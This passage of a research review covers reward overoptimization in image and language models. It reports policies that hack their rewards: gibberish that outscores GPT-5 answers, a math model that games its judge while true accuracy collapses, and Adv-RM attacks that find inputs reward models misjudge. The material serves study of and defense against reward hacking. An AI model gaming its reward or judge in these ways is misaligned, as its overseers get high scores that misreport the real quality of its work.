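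| Dataset and reward | Backpropagation | Scores only |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-64, one encoder | 21.7 ± 1.3 | 18.8 ± 2.0 |
| ImageNet-64, four encoders | 19.8 ± 0.2 | 18.6 ± 1.6 |
| COCO, one encoder | 31.8 ± 0.2 | 27.4 ± 0.8 |
| COCO, four encoders | 29.6 ± 0.6 | 26.4 ± 0.8 |

Training on scores alone gave better images in all four cases, although the ImageNet differences are small compared with the variation between runs. On COCO with one encoder, backpropagation left the generator no better than before training, when its FID was 31.5. Tighkhorshid and colleagues suggest that backpropagation follows the encoder's gradient exactly, even in directions that raise the score without improving the image, while the randomness in policy-gradient training smooths these directions out.

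The experiment doesn't isolate this effect, because the backpropagation runs also used a shortened backward pass and a sampler without random noise. The reward measured resemblance to another model's images, not human preference. In score-only training, the reward also kept rising after image quality had leveled off.

Other recent experiments show each family of methods producing worse outputs when it optimizes a flawed reward. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) optimized an image generator for CLIP alone. Their training pipeline backpropagates through the reward. CLIP measures how well an image matches its prompt, and it predicted human choices only 60% of the time. After 200 steps, the CLIP score had risen by 3.4%, while scores from two models of human preference had barely changed. After 400 steps, the CLIP score was up 7.3%,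 but the preference scores had fallen by 2.8% and 4.4%.

Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared methods that do not backpropagate through the reward in *Explore or Converge?*. They trained with each method until the score from an aesthetic reward model rose from 5.5 to about 6, then measured FID (lower is better). FID was 95 for DDPO, 63 for DPOK, which is similar but adds a KL penalty, and 49 for their own method. FID therefore varied by almost a factor of two among methods with nearly equal reward and the same kind of access.

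These results seem to conflict with those of Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), who found in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* that a KL penalty mainly delays the damage. When their runs with and without the penalty reached similar rewards, the images showed similar flaws. However, they judged this by eye, and DPOK and DDPO may differ in more than the penalty.

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, also saw images deteriorate under score-only training. When they rewarded legible text, the generator produced noisy images with blurred backgrounds. Penalizing only the roughly 10% of images on which several reward models disagreed most was enough to prevent this. *Gradual Fine-Tuning for Flow Matching Models* (2026) likewise lists instability and reward exploitation as problems for reward-based training in general when the reward is a learned approximation.

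### Why text is harder to differentiate

Language models produce discrete tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A reward model turns each token into a vector of numbers, so an optimizer with access to the weights can compute the gradient of the reward with respect to that vector. But a small step along the gradient leads to a vector that matches no token.

Moving a token's vector along the gradient can raise the score, but the nearest real token may well score lower than the original. Suppose a token's vector has just one number, $v$, and the score is $0.6v - v^2$. The current token has $v = 0$, where the score is 0 and its slope is 0.6, so the gradient favors a larger $v$. If the only other token has $v = 1$, switching to it lowers the score to −0.4. The gradient is accurate only for small changes in $v$, and switching tokens changes $v$ by 1.

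Sampling a token is also a discrete choice, so backpropagation cannot directly carry the reward gradient through a sampled response to the policy's weights, as it can through a generated image. This is one reason RLHF for language models relies on policy gradients.

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) write that the discreteness of text makes it harder to measure how robust reward models are. Their method, Adv-RM, uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to find bad responses that a target reward model scores highly. The training uses scores from the target and from a second reward model. Adv-RM succeeded over 80% of the time against three leading reward models, the largest with 340 billion parameters. An attempt counted as a success if the target scored the bad response above an ordinary one but human or AI judges did not prefer it.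 Some of the successful responses had no punctuation, and others had random text in the middle.

Ordinary overoptimization finds such failures much less often. In a test where a large reward model replaced human judgment, Adv-RM succeeded on all 128 prompts, while a policy trained against the target for three times the best number of steps succeeded on about 8%.

Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 of these failures to the preference data as rejected responses and retrained the reward model. After two rounds the attack stopped working, and RLHF could run for three times as many steps before the policy began to exploit the reward. The added comparisons helped because they covered responses that the original data lacked, even though a thousand comparisons hardly change a query budget.

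Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, found more extreme failures using only the target's scores. The target, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, ranked first on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. They trained language models to produce meaningless text in two ways and compared the text's scores with those of answers written by GPT-5.

| Text | Mean reward | Scored above GPT-5's answer |
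|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reference answers | 17.48 | – |
| Gibberish, first method | 33.64 | 97.6% |
| Gibberish, second method | 43.78 | 100% |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |

The second method produced 800 responses to 100 prompts, and every one outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 26.3-point lead means a person would have about a four in a trillion chance of preferring GPT-5's answer.

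Random tokens scored low, so the reward model does not give high scores to nonsense in general. The optimizer had to search for the kinds of nonsense that score high, and scores were enough to guide that search. Hiding a reward model's weights and gradients therefore does not protect it from severe exploitation. Zhang and colleagues also exploited Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the reward model used to train Rufus-Air. That doesn't mean Rufus-Air learned to write gibberish, since its policy started from ordinary language and trained for only 29 iterations before release.

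## Experiments on evaluation counts and overoptimization

Query budgets alone do not explain overoptimization. In experiments, the damage grows with the number of reward evaluations only when the optimization method, the reward model and the data stay the same. There is fairly good experimental evidence that the damage shrinks when the reward model is trained on more comparisons.

### A gold model in place of annotators

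Tracking true quality during optimization would take a great many human labels because successive policies differ only slightly, so Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, in place of human labelers. In each pair of responses, the one with the higher gold score always counted as preferred. Gao and colleagues held out 10% of the 100,000 synthetic comparisons to measure validation loss. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each of the smaller "proxy" reward models, which had 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and recorded the gold score during optimization.

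They measured optimization by $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, where KL is the divergence from the starting policy. With the starting policy's average score set to 0, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d),$$

with separate values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast quality rises at first and $\beta$ how strongly the curve bends down. The best-of-N curve is a parabola that peaks at $d^* = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and falls more gradually afterward. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$.

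Gao and colleagues chose the parabola after seeing results only up to $N$ = 1,000, then tested it with $N$ up to 60,000. This extended the distance only modestly. By the formula given earlier, $\mathrm{KL} = \log N - (N-1)/N$, sixty times as many evaluations add about 4 nats and raise $d$ by 30%, from 2.43 to 3.16.

The parabola implies that the share of the peak gain left at distance $d$ is $1-(d/d^*-1)^2$. If the gold score peaks at $N$ = 1,000, 91% of the gain is still left at $N$ = 60,000, and losing all of it would take about 50 billion draws per prompt. More evaluations eventually lower the gold score under best-of-N sampling, but extremely slowly.

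Individual prompts follow the average curve only loosely. When Gao and colleagues asked what is full of holes but still holds water, the answer with the highest proxy score among 10 was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 answers, the highest proxy score went to one about a tornado, which had a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it went to one about potholes, which had a gold score of 0.55.

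### Draws and training steps

In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of evaluations. Doubling the length of such a run roughly doubles $d$, whereas doubling $N$ in best-of-$N$ sampling adds at most 0.69 nats to the divergence.

The number of evaluations per prompt is also a misleading measure of how far optimization moves a policy. InstructGPT's training run scored about eight responses for each prompt in its pool, while best-of-60,000 scores 60,000, yet reinforcement learning can move a policy much farther. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports PPO runs that went past 200 nats of KL divergence. Best-of-N sampling would need about $10^{87}$ draws per prompt to go that far.

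KL divergence isn't a fair basis for comparing the two methods either. At the same divergence, reinforcement learning had improved the policy less than best-of-N, and had also damaged it less. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes to a policy add to its divergence without affecting either score. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) calculates the largest reward gain any policy can achieve at a given divergence. Best-of-N came close to this limit for $N$ up to 10,000, while PPO, GRPO and direct preference optimization fell well short. These are gains in the reward being optimized, so the comparison covers efficiency but not damage.

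The proxy score was a better common measure for comparing Gao and colleagues' two methods. At equal proxy scores, the methods had more similar gold scores, although reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores and later reached a higher peak gold score.

Larger policies did not overoptimize more. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better. Its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. It limited how far the policy moved but did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

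### More comparisons or more passes

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that point, more comparisons led to higher gold scores and less overoptimization. Gao and colleagues checked whether the poor results with the smallest datasets were due to too few training steps.

| Training data | Passes | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons | 1 | 0.686 |
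| 2,000 comparisons | 4 | 0.684 |
| 8,000 comparisons | 1 | 0.655 |

A model that guesses at random has a loss of 0.693. The last two rows involve the same number of training steps, but new comparisons improved the gold score after optimization, while four passes over the old ones left it unchanged. This agrees with the theory, where $n$ counts independent samples, not how many times an algorithm reads them.

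Extra comparisons could have reduced several kinds of error at once, so the result does not show that sampling error caused the damage. Eight thousand comparisons describe the original population more precisely, but they also include more kinds of unusual responses. Every proxy was also smaller than the gold model and may have been unable to reproduce its judgments even with unlimited data.

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a model in which the quality of each response is an independent normal draw with standard deviation $\sigma$. A dataset of $M$ comparisons then says nothing about responses outside it, and it contains at most $2M$ responses. If a fraction $p$ of all responses suits a given prompt, the policy has about $2pM$ informed choices. The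 best of $m$ normal draws lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the average. A divergence of $K$ separately limits the gain to $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, so the true gain $\Delta$ satisfies

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

For best-of-N, $K$ is about $\log N - 1$. Once $N$ is well above $pM$, drawing more responses cannot raise the limit on true quality. The useful number of evaluations per prompt therefore grows in proportion to the number of comparisons, whereas the query budget with added noise grows with the square of that number. The first limit concerns how good the chosen response can be, and the second concerns how accurately a curator can report averages.

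Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on $M$ comparisons, with $M$ from 600 to 300,000, and ran best-of-N on 128 new prompts, with $N$ up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for $M$. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the results for this proxy don't distinguish between the two logarithmic forms. Under either form, returns from more data diminish quickly. Increasing $M$ 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, multiplies $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 1.4.

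The larger datasets had more prompts, each with 300 comparisons, and the smallest dataset covered only two prompts. The results therefore don't separate the benefit of more comparisons from the benefit of more varied prompts.

It is unclear whether a reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons predicts the results of optimization better than either count does. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxies with equal validation loss are equally robust to optimization. But *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) notes that earlier evaluations treat accuracy on fixed comparisons and the quality of the resulting policy as separate properties.

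### Heavy reuse on Kaggle

Kaggle competitions offer a cleaner test of sampling error. Kaggle usually splits the test examples at random into a public part and a private part. Competitors see their public scores throughout the competition and their private scores only at the end. A model that has overfitted to the public examples should do worse on the private ones. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* made this comparison for 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each.

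The table below lists three of the most popular contests, with query budgets for a tolerance of 0.05, again leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Kaggle adds no noise to the scores it reports, so the budget for plain averages applies. The last column compares public and private accuracy among the top tenth of submissions.

| Contest | Submissions | Public examples | Budget, plain averages | Budget, added noise | Public accuracy |
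|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance purchases | 24,532 | 59,657 | 149 | 22,000 | About 1 point too high |
| Speech recognition | 24,263 | 3,171 | 8 | 63 | About 1 point too low |
| Product images | 5,859 | 530,455 | 1,300 | 1.8 million | Nearly equal |

The speech contest exceeded its budget about 3,000-fold, yet its public scores slightly understated private accuracy. If its labels had been coin flips, the majority-vote attack could have reached about 99% accuracy on the public examples with the same number of submissions. Public scores also understated performance in Blum and Hardt's photo-quality contest, where the 50 leading submissions generally had slightly higher losses on the 3,600 public examples than on the private ones.

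Reuse did have some effect. The gaps were often larger than random splitting would produce, especially among the top submissions, and were smallest for each team's first submission. But with test sets this large, even a tiny gap is statistically significant, and similar models tend to have similar gaps.

Five of the 34 contests scored by accuracy had much larger gaps. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* traces most of them to very small test sets or non-random splits. One contest had only 90 public examples, and another used brain recordings from just seven people. The analysis suggests 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

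### Why reuse did so little harm

The explanations so far are that competitors build only on clear improvements, forget old results, work on problems with many classes, or submit models that make similar predictions. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measures how much similar predictions help. Suppose that on only 5% of examples, one classifier is right and the other is wrong. On 10,000 test examples, the difference between their measured accuracies then has a standard error of at most 0.22 percentage points, compared with 0.71 for two classifiers that guess by coin flip. So if the first classifier's score is accurate, the second's probably is too.

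Mania and colleagues found that ImageNet models' predictions agree far more often than their accuracies alone would imply. Accounting for this similarity let the same test set reliably evaluate about four times as many models fixed in advance. Models tried during automated searches on CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark, were also very similar, so human habits alone do not explain the similarity.

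Later evidence mostly agrees, with some exceptions. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes as surprising that ImageNet models kept nearly the same ranking on new images despite years of heavy reuse of the benchmark. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), by contrast, shows contests with large differences between public and private scores and attributes them to overfitting. It selected those contests for their large gaps, so they do not show how common such overfitting is.

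Small test sets remain a concern. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organizers of the ARC Prize, a reasoning competition, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024. They acknowledged a risk of overfitting, but the number of scores alone does not show how much occurred.

The Kaggle results show that a sample can stay reliable under far more adaptive queries than the worst-case budget allows, but they do not show this for a reward model. Many teams made the 24,000 submissions, so no single analyst adapted that many times. The public and private examples also usually came from one population, whereas a policy under training moves away from the population that supplied the comparisons and in extreme cases produces gibberish. The meta-analysis suggests that such changes in the data may be a more pressing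 problem than reuse, because some of its largest gaps came from splits that were not random.

### New labels between rounds

Developers can respond to this shift by collecting labels during training. In iterated RLHF, annotators compare responses from the latest policy, and developers fit a new reward model and start another round of training.

In the theory's terms, the new labels are a fresh sample. The latest policy was fixed before anyone collected them, so it cannot have adapted to their peculiarities, and the query budget restarts. This is sample splitting spread over time. At a tolerance of 0.1, a round of 1,000 comparisons supports about 100 queries with added noise, so four rounds support about 400, while collecting all 4,000 comparisons at the start would support about 1,600. Waiting therefore reduces the total query budget, but it adds comparisons between the kinds of responses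 that the policy now writes.

Wolf and colleagues tested four rounds with 1,000 comparisons each. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled the comparisons, and the proxy models had 70 million or 160 million parameters. In each round, they trained a 410-million-parameter policy with PPO for 6,000 steps. In the first round, the gold score fell below its starting level once the policy had diverged by about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at high divergence if each round's training restarted from the original policy. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth in every variant.

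The best variant fitted each reward model to all the comparisons collected so far. This partly undid the fresh start, because earlier comparisons had shaped the policies that wrote later responses. Using only the newest 1,000 comparisons kept the labels fresh but gave lower gold scores. In round four, though, the pooled dataset was four times as large. At equal size, a mixture of old and new comparisons did slightly better than new ones alone, so statistical freshness does not seem to have mattered much here.

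Wolf and colleagues' design cannot separate three possible benefits of iteration: fresh labels, more labels, and labels on more relevant responses. A reward model fitted to 4,000 comparisons of the *starting* policy's responses would be a useful control. The first round also had only 1,000 comparisons, below the 2,000 at which Gao and colleagues' proxies began to improve. The models differ, but some of the early progress may simply reflect having enough data.

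Gao and colleagues had predicted diminishing returns from iteration. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay constant and distances add up across rounds, splitting a run of total length $d$ into $k$ rounds raises the final gold score by $\beta d\log k$. Going from one round to two adds $0.69\,\beta d$, a third round adds another $0.41\,\beta d$, and a fourth adds $0.29\,\beta d$. The formula has no plateau and assumes the reward model is equally good in every round, which was not true of the pooled variant.

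When training continued from the previous round's policy instead of restarting, a policy that had overoptimized did not recover under better reward models, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes a proof that progress on benchmarks can similarly stall after a few rounds when researchers alternate between fitting models and collecting examples designed to make them fail.

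### Scoring with several reward models

An ensemble reduces the damage from overoptimization even though it increases the number of evaluations. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same comparisons, with different random seeds for the output layer and data order. They combined the scores using the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

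If four models give a response 2 points and the fifth gives it 7, the mean is 3 and the minimum is 2. The variance is 4, so subtracting half of it from the mean leaves 1. Using the minimum or the variance penalty makes it harder to get a high score with a response that only one model overrates.

Coste and colleagues ran best-of-N with $N$ up to 12,500. In some experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. Using a single reward model led to overoptimization, as did using the ensemble mean when labels were noisy. The two cautious rules showed no overoptimization, even though an ensemble of five requires 62,500 reward evaluations per prompt at the largest $N$. Ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

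Under PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization on their own and prevented it when combined with a small KL penalty. Preventing it with a single reward model required a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the gold score.

Training five models does not enlarge the query budget, because they all use the same sample of comparisons. Only the seeds differ, so disagreement between the models measures instability in training. An unrepresentative sample would bias all five in the same way. Coste and colleagues considered giving each model less data but kept the full dataset, because smaller datasets produce weaker reward models.

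Shared errors limit how well ensembles prevent exploitation. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles worked better when their members had different pretraining seeds, not just different fine-tuning seeds. Some exploitation still remained because every member made similar mistakes. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove more generally that, as an ensemble grows, a policy optimized against its mean approaches the policy that the average of all possible training runs would produce, with an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$ for $m$ members. Any bias in that average therefore remains in the final policy.

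They also show that a weak KL penalty magnifies any remaining error in the reward model. With a penalty coefficient of $\lambda$, overrating a response by $e$ points multiplies its relative probability by $\exp(e/\lambda)$. A one-point error multiplies it by 7.4 when $\lambda$ = 0.5 and by about 22,000 when $\lambda$ = 0.1. The calculation assumes that the optimizer has already found the best policy, so it does not include the number of evaluations.

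### Flatter optima

Changing the optimizer can also reduce the damage without new labels or extra evaluations. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, penalize the size of the policy gradient. Their objective is

$$\max_\phi\; J(\phi) - \gamma\,\big\|\nabla_\phi J(\phi)\big\|^2,$$

where $\phi$ stands for the policy's weights, $J$ for its expected score and $\gamma$ for the strength of the penalty. The gradient is over the policy's parameters, unlike the reward model's input gradient, so the method needs only scores.

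The penalty steers training toward flat regions, where small changes to the policy's weights barely affect the score. Ackermann and colleagues argue that reward models are more accurate there. If true quality varies smoothly, two nearly identical responses should have similar quality, so if their scores differ greatly, at least one score must be wrong. A policy at a flat maximum rarely produces such pairs. Their proof assumes continuous outputs with normally distributed noise, and text does not meet that assumption.

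To apply the penalty, the algorithm computes the gradient, moves the weights slightly along it and computes the gradient again. It uses the same scored responses both times, so the number of reward evaluations per step does not change. In one set of experiments, GPT-4.1 nano supplied the preference labels and later judged the trained policies against reference responses. The table gives the policies' win rates.

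| Training method | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Gradient penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

For each model size, every method had the same maximum number of training steps, with early stopping. The final win rates still differed by up to 15 percentage points, so no one could have predicted them from the evaluation count alone.

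The same idea may explain why most of the measured gain in the off-policy correction experiments came from penalizing distance from a recent policy instead of the starting one. Ackermann and colleagues found that resetting the reference policy eventually leads to smaller gradients. As the gradients shrank between resets, the reward model's loss on the current policy's responses also fell. This is a correlation, and it doesn't show whether the errors the policy avoided came from the finite sample or from the network's limitations.

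Another of their experiments used no preference sample. They trained models on school mathematics problems, with a prompted language model judging each solution against the correct answer. Without a penalty, a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to get high scores from the judge while its true accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. Its accuracy reached 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with the gradient penalty. Nobody had fitted the judge to comparisons for this task, so there was no dataset whose query budget the run could have exceeded. The errors came from the judge itself, and repeated scoring allowed the policy to find them.

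A gradient penalty does not protect against errors that vary little between similar responses. If a reward model slightly overrates a broad class of responses, such as long ones, similar responses all get similar scores and the gradient can be small. Ackermann and colleagues did not observe this, but they warn that the penalty could then encourage exploitation, and that a small gradient would wrongly suggest that training was going well.
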